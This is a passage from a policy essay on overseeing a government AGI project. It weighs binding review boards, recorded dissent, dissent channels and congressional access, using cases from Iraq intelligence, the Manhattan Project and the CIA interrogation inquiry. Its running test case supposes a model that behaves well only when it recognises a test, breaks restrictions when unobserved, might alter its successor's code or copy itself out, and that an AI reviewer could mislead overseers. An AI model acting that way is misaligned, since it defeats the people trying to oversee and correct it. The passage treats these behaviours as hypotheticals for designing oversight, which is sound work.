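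Parts of the design are unsettled. For example, it lists the board as part of the project's leadership and leaves open whether members would keep jobs elsewhere. A board that also managed the project would come under pressure to meet its deadlines. To count as outside reviewers, members would need other employers and no responsibility for the project's progress.

### The case for a binding verdict

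The argument for giving outsiders a binding vote begins with the risk of irreversible harm. The Pentagon can usually repair or withdraw a faulty weapon, but the project might have no chance to correct its mistake if a model copied itself out of the project's computers or altered its successor without anyone noticing. That possibility makes a warning before deployment much more valuable than an investigation afterwards, though it does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

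The argument also assumes that leaders would sometimes reject a sound warning. The history of secret programmes supports this well enough. CIA managers overrode interrogators who raised doubts, and the Atomic Energy Commission withheld its worst estimate of a reactor accident. But this history cannot show how often leaders reject sound warnings.

Public pressure makes advice harder to reject. The nuclear safety board relied on public replies to its advice, and the privacy board's report on phone records came out during a public debate. A secret project would escape most of that pressure. Congressional committees could supply some of it if they received each warning and each reply, but they might act slowly or side with the project's leaders.

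Finally, the case for a binding verdict depends on the reviewers making better decisions than the leaders they overrule, and this is its weakest part. Outside experts may well be better at judging whether the evidence supports a claim about a model, but deciding how much risk to accept is a different task. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who evaluate AI products are not the right ones to weigh risks against benefits, and that they should inform democratic governments, which should decide. That argument mainly concerns companies' products, but it applies at least as strongly to a project meant to protect the country.

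#### Delay in a race

Suppose another month of tests would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, but raise the chance that a rival gets to AGI first from 20% to 23%. The extra month is worth taking only if the catastrophe would be more than three times as bad as the rival's success. AI experts could help estimate the percentages, but they have no special knowledge of how bad a rival's success would be.

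Supporters of a binding vote can reply that project leaders tend to exaggerate the harm a delay would do, and that a deadline could stop the board from delaying indefinitely. The board could have 30 days to decide, for instance, with one extension if it named the test it was waiting for. But if missing the deadline counted as approval, the project could get approval by supplying evidence slowly, so the deadline period should start only when the board has everything it asked for.

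#### An unelected veto

A binding verdict would let a few unelected scientists stop a programme that the president and Congress both wanted. One answer to this objection is for elected officials to set the acceptable level of risk in advance and ask the board only whether the evidence shows that the risk is within it. Nuclear regulators do something similar. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that reactor designers must show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. The proposed AGI board, however, would set its own thresholds, which strengthens the objection. The board would have a lot of discretion under either arrangement, because nobody can calculate the risk from an AI model as engineers calculate a reactor's.

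Another option is to let the president personally overrule the board in writing, after sending the board's reasons to the congressional intelligence committees. The verdict would then bind the project's director, who has the most immediate reason to want the model in use, but not the country's elected leader. This seems the most defensible version, though it would offer little protection against a president who had publicly promised AGI by a certain date.

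#### Leaks

The risk of leaks is an objection to having outside reviewers at all, whether or not their verdict binds, because they need the same information to give good advice as to cast a vote. Both outsiders and insiders have leaked secrets. Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War to the press in 1971, had worked with it at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with defence contracts. Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos. Five reviewers and a small staff would add little to the risk in a project with thousands of employees.

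#### Capture

Leaders could appoint sympathetic experts to a binding board, or reviewers could come to share the views of the people they meet every week. A supermajority rule makes a friendly board harder to assemble. If four of five members must approve, the president needs four reliable supporters rather than three. But two members who opposed AGI under any conditions could then block the project permanently.

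If their vote were binding, members would also probably lose their legal protection from dismissal. But the president would have a strong reason to fill empty seats, whereas the Energy Department has lost nothing obvious from the nuclear safety board's vacancies.

### The test case

Suppose the reviewers in the test case are an advisory board with no vacancies, an inspector on site, and powers like the nuclear safety board's. The inspector hears about the suspicious runs, and on the fifth day the board sends the government a draft recommendation to postpone the launch. The nuclear board's law gives the energy secretary 30 days to comment on a draft and another 45 to answer the final version. On that timetable, the answer could arrive on day 80, by which time the model would have spent 66 days writing code for its successor.

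The director could read the draft sooner and agree with it. An honest director who had missed the importance of the runs might be grateful, but one who had already decided to launch would only have to write a polite reply, which almost nobody would see.

If the board's verdict were binding, the director would need four votes by the fourteenth day. Two members who wanted to know whether the model was hiding its behaviour could delay the launch until someone repeated the runs. They could also compromise, since Hastings-Woodhouse would let the board approve a model for some uses and not others. For example, the model might at first analyse old experiments, with no access to its successor's code.

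If the new runs showed that the tests had been unclear, the project would have lost a few weeks of a three-month lead for nothing. If they showed that the model behaved well only when watched, the board would have kept it away from its successor.

A determined president could dismiss the two doubters. If Congress had required approval by four-fifths of the members in office, the remaining three could approve the launch that afternoon. If it had required four votes, the president would first have to find a replacement and persuade the Senate to confirm them.

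## Mandatory recording of dissent

If the rules require dissenters to put their objections in writing, those objections stay on record even if the dissenters are later dismissed. A mandatory record of dissent costs little, needs no new office, and leaves the decision with the project's leaders. Leaders can therefore easily be persuaded to accept it, but they can also easily ignore the objections it contains.

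A rule that dissent must be recorded can impose up to three duties: to write a disagreement down, to send it to the decision-maker, and to answer it. Organisations often perform one and neglect the others. In the CIA's interrogation programme, supervisors sometimes told officers not to put their concerns in writing. In Israel, devil's advocates sent written warnings to senior commanders, but nobody had to reply.

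### The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' joint judgment, and an agency that disagrees can have its own view included. In September 2002, while Congress was debating war against Iraq, several senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The agencies finished it in about three weeks, although estimates normally take months. Most agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

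That conclusion depended heavily on Iraq's attempt to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy, which the United States learned about in early 2001. CIA analysts thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to separate the isotope used in bombs. The Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely to be bodies for artillery rockets.

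The technical evidence favoured the Energy Department, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The tubes' walls were about three times as thick as those of the early centrifuge that the CIA thought they resembled, which would have made the rotors heavier and harder to spin. The centrifuge's designer, Gernot Zippe, confirmed to Energy's analysts that its walls were no more than 1 millimetre thick. A CIA chart in the estimate put them at 2.8 millimetres. The chart also left out the rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, which were the same size and alloy as the new ones.

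The CIA could answer that Iraq often bought more than it needed, and that the Army's experts on conventional weapons thought the tubes a poor choice for rockets. Iraq had also hidden a large nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, so the agency suspected that the rockets were a cover story. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, criticised this reasoning in 2005. According to its *Case Study*, analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved", because they treated contrary evidence as a sign of Iraqi deception.

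The CIA did not consult its critics at the Energy Department when it had contractors spin some of the tubes to test the theory. When Senate staff asked why, a CIA analyst said the agency was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

The State Department's intelligence bureau, known as INR, dissented more broadly. It accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and also found no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department thought Iraq had, but based that view on other evidence, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets.

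### Where the dissents went

The estimate included both dissents. In the declassified *Key Judgments* (2002), the Energy Department's objection takes up one sentence in parentheses, and INR's view of the nuclear programme is in a separate passage after the main judgments. INR's warning that claims about Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" appeared in an annex, on page 84.

The estimate's count of agencies was accurate, but it could also have misled a hurried reader about how evenly the experts were divided. The estimate attributed the centrifuge theory to "most agencies", but two of the agencies in that majority mainly collected intelligence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the four agencies that analysed all the available evidence were split two against two on the tubes.

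The disagreement nevertheless reached President George W. Bush. Mother Jones reported that a summary written for him included INR and the Energy Department's view that the tubes were more likely meant for conventional weapons. Three months later, in his State of the Union address, Bush cited the tubes as evidence of Iraq's nuclear ambitions and did not mention the dispute. The dissenters had recorded their view and the agencies had delivered it, but no rule required Bush or his advisers to explain why they had set it aside.

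Recorded dissents did not always reach the president. In December 2002 CIA analysts reviewed Iraq's official declaration of its weapons programmes and complained that it failed to explain the tubes or the supposed uranium purchases. They titled their paper a "U.S. analysis", and it went to the president without the dissents recorded in October. An INR analyst objected by email, but talking points based on the paper also left them out two weeks later. An Energy Department analyst predicted that the administration would "ultimately look foolish" over both claims. The CIA already knew what INR and the Energy Department thought, but nothing ensured that their dissents would accompany the claims when they were repeated.

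### What the public version left out

On 4 October 2002, about a week before Congress voted to authorise the war, the CIA published an unclassified paper based partly on the estimate. *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), by Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller of the Carnegie Endowment, compares the two. The public paper dropped the words "we judge" or "we assess" from five main findings, which presented opinions as facts. It also omitted a list showing how confident the agencies were in each judgment, and an admission that they lacked specific information on many parts of Iraq's programmes.

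The public paper attributed the competing views on the tubes only to "most" and "some" specialists, so readers could not tell that the "some" included the government's own nuclear experts. It also left out that the Air Force, the leading authority on drones, doubted Iraq was building them mainly to spread germs or chemicals.

The officer in charge told the Senate committee that he had removed "we" because he did not know whose name would be on the paper. Other officials said that revealing the dispute over the tubes might have shown Iraq that it could believably claim they were for rockets. That was a reasonable ground for secrecy, but the omission still misled readers. The public version also dropped a claim that Iraq probably had genetically engineered biological weapons, so not every change made Iraq look more dangerous.

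After the invasion, American investigators concluded that the tubes were for rockets and that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. INR and the Energy Department had been right about the tubes, but the Energy Department had wrongly believed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, and even INR had thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear weapons capabilities. Someone who read the dissents would have found the case for war weaker, but would not have learned that there was no programme.

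### Whether political pressure caused the error

The Senate committee and the presidential commission that examined the intelligence on Iraq's weapons both blamed poor analysis. The committee found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgments. The commission reached the same conclusion and reported that analysts all denied altering a judgment because of political pressure.

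The commission acknowledged that analysts worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom", according to the Arms Control Association. Slate's *The Big Idea* objected that the commission had in effect counted only explicit demands as politicisation. Democrats on the Senate committee also disagreed with its conclusion and accused the administration of interfering in analysis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*.

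Some evidence supports the critics. CIA staff had started the public paper in May 2002 at the request of a White House committee, months before senators asked for the estimate. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados used a July draft of that paper to argue that the push for war had come before the intelligence findings. The Senate committee concluded in 2008 that the administration had made several public claims that the intelligence available at the time did not support, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

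Pressure on analysts can discourage later dissent even when it doesn't change the judgment in dispute. An INR analyst reviewing a speech by a State Department under secretary wrote that the bureau did "NOT" concur with its passage on Cuban biological weapons. The analyst told the Senate committee that the under secretary berated him and later tried to have him taken off his subject. He kept his post and suffered no formal penalty, but his managers told him to limit contact with the under secretary's office, and one called his choice of words "entirely inappropriate". A colleague who saw this might have softened or withheld their next objection.

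### Analytic standards and the ombudsman

In 2004 Congress required national estimates to present alternative conclusions, separate evidence from assumptions, and describe their uncertainties. A 2007 directive set similar standards for analysis across the intelligence agencies. The 2004 law also required the new director of national intelligence to appoint someone to hear analysts' complaints about politicisation, now called the analytic ombudsman.

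The standards appear to have improved what the public saw. In November 2007 the agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003, an unwelcome finding for an administration that had been warning about Iran. The published summary kept the confidence levels and named the Energy Department as less sure that the whole programme had stopped. It avoided two of the main faults of the 2002 paper, though one estimate is limited evidence.

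An ombudsman is harder to assess. The CIA had had one since 1992, and he investigated a complaint about a June 2002 paper on Iraq's links with al-Qaeda. The paper drew connections aggressively and was published without the agreement of the CIA's Middle East analysts. The ombudsman spoke to about 24 people, around six of whom mentioned pressure from the administration. All of them denied that anyone had pushed their analysis further than they were comfortable with, and he found no politicisation. The complaint was oral and he wrote no report on it, so Senate staff had to reconstruct the matter through interviews.

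The newer office has produced franker findings. In January 2021, two months after the 2020 election, the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, told the Senate committee that politics had affected analysis of foreign interference in the election. He criticised managers for softening or delaying work on Russia, and analysts for holding back work on China because they disliked the administration's policies.

### The removals of 2025

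In March 2025 President Trump invoked a wartime law to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, asserting that Venezuela's government was directing it. The National Intelligence Council, which prepares the agencies' joint assessments, concluded in April that the government probably was not directing the gang's operations in the United States. The council's memorandum recorded a partial dissent by the FBI, whose analysts thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate. The New York Times later reported that an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had asked for a rewrite so that critics could not use the document against her or the president, but the analysts kept their main judgment.

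In May, soon after a declassified version came out, Gabbard removed the council's acting chairman, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence.

In August Defence Secretary Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two months earlier, the press had obtained the agency's preliminary assessment that American air strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months. Trump had said the strikes had obliterated it. The agency had low confidence in its assessment, and the CIA's director soon cited newer evidence that the damage would take years to repair. The Pentagon gave no detailed reason for dismissing Kruse.

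The people who would write the next assessment could reasonably suspect that the three officials lost their jobs because of these assessments, though the timing does not prove it. The Venezuela memorandum met the post-Iraq standards well, including both a statement of confidence and the FBI's dissent. But neither the standards nor the ombudsman protected its writers' superiors from removal.

The case also shows that a right to dissent does not always help the people leaders want to silence. The majority held the unwelcome view on Venezuela, and the recorded dissent was closer to the president's position. An AGI project would need to protect its assessors' main finding as well as objections to it.

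### The scientists of 1945

The Manhattan Project had no formal channel for dissent. In June 1945 a committee of scientists at its Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. The Franck Report recommended first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place, and warned that a surprise attack would make a nuclear arms race harder to prevent. Franck took the report to Washington but could not meet Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. He left it with Stimson's office, and historians doubt that Stimson ever read it.

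Stimson's advisers asked a panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, whether a demonstration could replace an attack. The panel reported on 16 June that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. It also told the government that scientists disagreed, and that they had no special competence in political and military questions. The panel's summary of the disagreement was fair, but it left out Franck's argument about an arms race.

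In July another Chicago physicist, Leo Szilard, organised a petition to President Harry Truman, which about 70 people signed. It asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Szilard sent it through official channels, and several people handled it before it reached General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. Groves held it until 1 August. Truman was abroad, and there is no evidence that he saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later.

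Truman might well have rejected both documents. The scientists were also disputing how to use a working weapon, which was more a political decision than a technical one. But because of secrecy, the petition's signatories could lawfully reach Truman only through a route that their own project controlled, so Groves could block the petition just by delaying it.

### Official dissent channels

The State Department created its dissent channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats who disagree with a policy can send a message to the department's policy planning staff, who must pass it to senior leaders and normally reply within about two months. The rules forbid reprisals. Diplomats used the channel most in the 1970s, and in later decades they typically sent only a handful of messages a year.

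The replies rarely announce a change of policy. One possible exception came in July 2021, when about two dozen staff at the American embassy in Kabul sent a cable warning that the Afghan government could soon collapse and urging a faster evacuation. Kabul fell a month later. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had read the cable, but the department was already preparing evacuation flights, so it is hard to tell how much difference it made.

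Some dissenters have faced retaliation. In April 1971, Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka, forwarded his staff's protest against American silence about massacres in what is now Bangladesh, and President Richard Nixon had him recalled. In 2017, after about 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against Trump's travel ban, the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or leave. Retaliation may be uncommon, but a few well-known cases can deter many other people from filing a dissent.

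The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a process better suited to technical arguments. An employee who disagrees with a safety decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, examines the issue. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, used the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing professional opinion process to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The review panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he filed. The panel may have been right, and Peck got a reasoned answer that outsiders could eventually read. But the plant kept running throughout, and an AGI project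 could not safely let a model keep changing its successor's code while a similar dissent was under review.

In a 2018 internal study at the commission, some employees said they believed that raising differing views had harmed their appraisals or careers. Such reports are hard to verify, since people who lose an argument may blame retaliation for an ordinary setback. They still matter because colleagues deciding whether to file a dissent will probably hear them.

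### A channel that has to settle the dispute

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that an AGI project adopt something like the nuclear commission's process. The process would have to include an attempt to resolve each disagreement, and both contractors and government employees could use it. Members of the project's internal audit team might serve on the panel. Dissenters could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue their case, and they could appeal.

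A duty to resolve disputes would have helped in 2002. A neutral panel could have brought together experts from the CIA and the Energy Department, asked Zippe about his centrifuge, and compared the new tubes with Iraq's rockets. It could have quickly corrected the figure for the tubes' wall thickness, though it might not have settled whether Iraq wanted nuclear weapons.

Many disputes about models would be hard to settle. For example, two teams might disagree about whether a model is hiding its aims, and no one may have a test that can decide between them. A panel under orders to reach consensus might then settle on vague wording that both sides could sign, as the CIA did in the argument over enemy numbers in Vietnam. The panel would do better to report that the dispute is unresolved, name the experiment most likely to settle it, and send both arguments to the project's board.

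The choice of auditors is also questionable, because they would have the same difficulties as an inspector general asked to judge a model. A panel would avoid some of these problems if the dissenter, the team whose work is in dispute, and an outside body each chose one member.

Staff who use the dissent channel would also need clearer legal protection. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the federal office that handles whistleblower cases has called it "untested" whether existing law protects people who use such channels. Congress could settle the question by naming the project's channel in the whistleblower laws. The Project On Government Oversight has recommended a similar change for federal employees.

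Urgent warnings would need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a government system for sending the most urgent intelligence to the president and other leaders. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Technical staff would need authority to send warnings themselves, because a faster system would not help if the project's director had to approve each message.

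If the dissent channel is demanding, staff could file weak objections to slow a project they opposed, and managers might avoid writing anything down because any document could start a dispute. The panel could dismiss repetitive complaints quickly, with brief reasons. It would be harder to stop leaders from moving their real discussions into unrecorded conversations, as politicians under disclosure laws sometimes do.

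### Anonymity in a small group

Even when a surrogate withholds a dissenter's name, the director can often work out who had the information. Suppose twelve people have access to a compartment and only four saw a model's suspicious runs. An anonymous complaint describing those runs has four possible authors, and the director may know that three of them disagree with it, which leaves one. Computer logs showing who opened which file could also narrow the list.

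Removing the identifying details would protect the author but weaken the complaint, because a warning that "some tests may be unreliable" gives the panel little to investigate. Anonymity therefore works better for general problems, such as managers rushing every evaluation, than for a finding that only a few people could have made.

A project could make dissent less conspicuous by requiring an opinion from everyone. Before each decision to deploy a model, all twelve people could separately write down their estimate of the risk, their main reason and the evidence that would change their mind. The board would receive all twelve statements. Doubters would not have to volunteer as critics, though leaders could still read the names. Writing the estimates before any group discussion would also make it harder for a confident manager to sway them.

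If dissent had to be recorded, a sudden change from doubt to agreement would appear in the record, and an inspector general could ask what had caused it. People could still write what their managers wanted.

### When AI does the work of possible dissenters

All of these channels depend on people doing enough of the work to notice a problem and object. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that AI could remove this check as it replaces officials and soldiers who might refuse or delay an unlawful order. Its example is South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

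An AGI project could lose dissent less dramatically, without anyone being silenced. When thirty people run tests and read transcripts, any of them could become uneasy about what they see. If AI agents take over most of that work and only three people remain to supervise them, those three may be the only ones who know enough to object, and they may see only the agents' summaries.

AI systems could replace some of what is lost. They create records as they work, and Forethought proposes that governments keep comprehensive logs of their AI use, with software that flags suspicious behaviour to courts or congressional committees. A project could also have its AI agents, which unlike employees would have no careers to protect, write an objection whenever the evidence did not support a safety finding.

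An AI model's developers would decide how readily it objected. A director who found its objections tiresome could have engineers train the next version to raise fewer, and the change might look like an ordinary product improvement. Staff could check for this by planting flawed safety findings, as they would to test an AI reviewer, but a model that recognised the exercise could still mislead them. At least some people who understood the evidence would therefore still have to read it themselves.

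### The test case

Suppose the project in the test case requires every safety finding to include any dissent, and the four people who saw the suspicious runs write a dissent on the first day. The director can no longer present the model's perfect score on the required tests as the whole finding. If someone later asks what the project knew, there will be a record with a date on it.

The director could still decide where the dissent goes. He or she might reduce it to one sentence in parentheses, saying that a minority of staff have concerns about the tests, and put the evidence in an annex that the president's advisers cannot open. The rules could prevent this by letting the dissenters write their own summary and requiring it to appear on the same page and in the same compartment as the main finding, and in any later paper that repeats the finding.

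Requiring a reply would put more pressure on the director. The reply would have to explain why the model broke restrictions more often when it showed no sign of suspecting a test. The director might answer that the tests stated the rules more clearly, which could well be true. An honest director who wrote that down would probably notice that nobody had checked, and might order the check before launch, but a director determined to launch could give the same answer and go ahead.

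A panel might settle the matter by having the runs repeated with equally clear rules, but probably not before the launch. Congress or the board could require the launch to wait for the panel, with a limit of perhaps 30 days so that one stubborn employee could not stop the project indefinitely.

A surrogate would do little for the four people who ran the tests, because the director already knows who they are and could still move them to the next model. Their dissent would stay on file, but the people who know how to repeat the runs might be busy elsewhere when the panel needs them.

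## Access for the legislature

The dissent in the test case would stay in the project's files, where only the executive branch could read it. If Congress had access to those files, it could act on the dissent, because its members do not work for the president and they vote on the government's spending. How much this helps depends on how many legislators learn about the model and what the rules let them do next.

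### Levels of access

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do. Holding office does not entitle a member to see any particular document, and the executive branch has several ways to limit who in Congress learns about a programme.

| Level | Who learns | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full committee | Every member of an intelligence or defence committee | Hold closed hearings, subpoena records, write limits into yearly bills |
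| Cleared staff | Committee employees whom the agency has admitted to the programme | Read the documents in full and tell members what to ask |
| Waived special access programme | The chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees | Object in private, or try to change the budget without telling most colleagues why |
| Gang of Eight | The party leaders in both chambers and the two senior members of each intelligence committee | Object in private to the president |
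| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Cleared auditors working for Congress | Check records and report to the committees, but not order changes |

The law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can report covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the United States hides its role, to the Gang of Eight alone. Building an AI model is not covert action, so this exception should not cover an AGI project. But the NSA's surveillance programme was not covert action either, and President George W. Bush's administration at first briefed only a few leaders on it. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president in 2003 that he could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or a lawyer. A senator told that a model behaves better when it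 recognises a test would have the same difficulty evaluating that finding without a technical adviser.

The Pentagon runs its most secret work as special access programmes. It must notify the defence committees 30 days before starting one and report on them every year. The defence secretary can waive the yearly report for a particular programme and inform only the committees' senior members. The Energy Department has a similar rule for its nuclear weapons work. The reports mainly cover a programme's purpose, cost and schedule, so an accurate report might leave out a model's behaviour entirely.

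GAO has less access to intelligence agencies than to the Pentagon, where its auditors documented the shrinking of the weapons-testing office. A 2011 directive requires intelligence agencies to cooperate with GAO but generally keeps its auditors away from core intelligence work. GAO also cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. It could therefore audit an AGI project more easily at the Pentagon or the Energy Department than at the NSA.

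A member of Congress who learns something alarming cannot safely announce it. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings, but their colleagues can still punish them for revealing secrets. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting. The Senate Intelligence Committee has a procedure for publishing a secret. If the president objects, the full Senate decides whether to publish. The Senate has apparently never used this procedure to overrule a president.

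### What Congress knew about the Manhattan Project

Almost nobody in Congress knew it was paying for the atomic bomb. At first the Army used money that Congress had voted under vague headings. By 1944 the sums were too large for that, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson told three House leaders about the project in February and four senators in June. They got the money approved without explaining its purpose to their colleagues.

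In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked Secretary of War Henry Stimson about a huge plant in Washington State. Stimson told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed to leave it alone. Truman got a full explanation only after he became president, almost two years later.

The congressional leaders who were told about the Manhattan Project kept the secret, and their trust was understandable in wartime. But they had no experts of their own, so they could do little beyond approving or refusing the money. They were in no position to ask whether the physicists had checked that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

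The cost of an AGI project would be harder for a government to hide than the cost of the atomic bomb, which was about $2 billion, or less than 1% of American war spending. Aschenbrenner expects an AGI project to need trillions, which is too much to hide under a vague budget heading. But Congress would have far less spending to vote on if private shareholders in a consortium paid for most of the chips and power.

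### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war Congress gave itself much better access. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a joint committee with nine members from each chamber and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later used in intelligence law. The committee hired its own expert staff and, unlike other joint committees, could send bills to both chambers. In 1954 Congress required the Defense Department to keep the committee informed about its nuclear work too.

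This access sometimes made the weapons safer. In December 1960, committee members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. They found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, in some places guarded by a single American sentry. Officers had tolerated this arrangement for years, but the visitors, who understood the bombs, objected. The committee pressed the new Kennedy administration to act, and in 1962 the president ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe.

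More often, the committee used its position to demand a bigger programme. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, lobbied Truman to go ahead, and Truman did. In November 1953 William Borden, the committee's former staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The letter led to the proceedings in which Oppenheimer, the programme's best-known sceptic, lost his clearance.

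The committee championed civilian reactors too. The law limiting the industry's liability for accidents is named after two of its members, Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson. Congress renewed that law in 1965, the same year the commission vaguely warned the committee about worse accidents.

Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, in *Government of the Atom* (1963), judged the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. They described how it and the Atomic Energy Commission had come to run the atomic programme together. Members who had spent years mastering a secret technology had also built careers on it, and few colleagues knew enough to contradict them. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among other committees.

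The committee could support the locks without giving anything up, because they were an improvement that let the programme continue. It did much worse when the safer course was to go slower, a choice that an AGI project's overseers would face often. Congress could reduce the risk of the same failure by giving equal access to a second committee, one that did not write the project's budget and whose members would gain little from the project's success.

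### The Senate committee and the CIA's documents

In March 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the CIA's interrogation programme, and it eventually found that the agency's claims of success were wrong. The committee had nearly every formal advantage, including members with a legal right to information, staff with clearances, and a new president who had already ended the programme.

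#### The terms of access

The CIA agreed to let Senate committee staff read its records in a building it had leased in northern Virginia, on computers it supplied, rather than send the records to the Senate. A section of the network was to be reserved for the committee. The agency paid contractors to read every document before the staff could see it. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, later told the Senate that millions of pages arrived without an index.

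The committee's Republicans withdrew within months because the attorney general had widened a criminal investigation into the interrogations and they thought witnesses would no longer talk. Their reason was fair, but their departure let critics call the resulting document partisan.

In 2010 committee staff noticed that files they had already read were missing. CIA personnel had removed about 870 documents in February and about 50 more in May. By Feinstein's account, the agency first denied removing them, then blamed the contractors, and then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. The CIA apologised that May. The White House separately held back about 9,400 documents while it considered whether to claim executive privilege, and the committee never received them.

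#### The search

Among the files, the staff found drafts of an internal CIA review of the same records. Leon Panetta had ordered the review when he was director. According to Feinstein, the review agreed with some of the committee's harshest findings, which the CIA disputed in its official reply of June 2013. Staff took a printed portion of the review back to the Senate, without the agency's permission, because they feared it would disappear as other documents had.

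The CIA considered the review a privileged internal document and suspected a security breach. Its officers searched the committee's side of the network. CIA director John Brennan told Feinstein about the search in January 2014. The agency's acting general counsel also asked the Justice Department to consider whether committee staff had committed a crime. He had worked on the interrogation programme, and Feinstein said the study named him more than 1,600 times.

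Feinstein made the dispute public in a Senate speech in March. Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked the Senate's computers. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, or caused others to, and that the criminal referral was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised to Feinstein and the committee's senior Republican. The Justice Department charged nobody on either side. A review board that Brennan appointed then recommended no punishment, reasoning that the rules for the shared network had been unclear and that the officers had acted reasonably.

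#### Publication

The committee approved the study in December 2012 but did not vote to release a summary until April 2014. The White House let the CIA lead the redactions, and the committee and the executive branch then argued for months, partly over whether the summary could use even false names for CIA officers. The roughly 500-page summary came out on 9 December 2014. Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2015, and the committee's new chairman, Richard Burr, asked the executive branch to return its copies of the full 6,700-page study, which is still secret. If the argument had lasted a few more weeks, the summary might have stayed secret too.

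The inquiry led Congress in 2015 to limit the whole government to the interrogation methods in an Army manual, so a later president could not restore the CIA's techniques by order alone. But the inquiry took more than five years and concerned a programme that had ended.

Congress's ability to oversee an AGI project would depend partly on where the evidence is kept. Congress could require the project to deliver indexed safety records to the committees' own secure computers and ban it from withdrawing any of them later. The model would be harder to move, because its weights would be among the country's most valuable secrets. Committee staff who wanted to test it would have to use the project's machines, where engineers could see every question they asked.

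### Money and legislation

What a committee learns in a closed session does not bind the president. Congress also cannot give a committee a veto over the project, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can change legal rights and duties only by passing a law. Congress's real powers over the project are legislation and control of its funding.

Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to pass a law over a president's veto. Refusing money is easier, since most programmes need a new appropriation every year and either chamber can decline to pass one. But the project would be one item in a huge bill that also pays the armed forces, and few members would delay soldiers' wages over a disputed test.

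Conditions on funding are easier to use. In December 2025 Congress withheld a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of military strikes on suspected drug boats. It could forbid an AGI project to spend money on deploying a model until 30 days after the committees receive the safety finding and the evidence behind it.

Presidents have found ways around congressional limits on funding. After Congress cut off military aid to Nicaragua's Contra rebels in 1984, White House staff raised money for them from foreign governments and secret arms sales. In 2003 Congress closed Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon plan to search vast amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism, but a classified part of the same law let some of the research continue elsewhere. Congress can also lose leverage by approving several years of funding at once. In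 2025 it gave the Pentagon about $150 billion to spend over several years, and a project funded with such money would not depend on a yearly vote.

### Party control and technical knowledge

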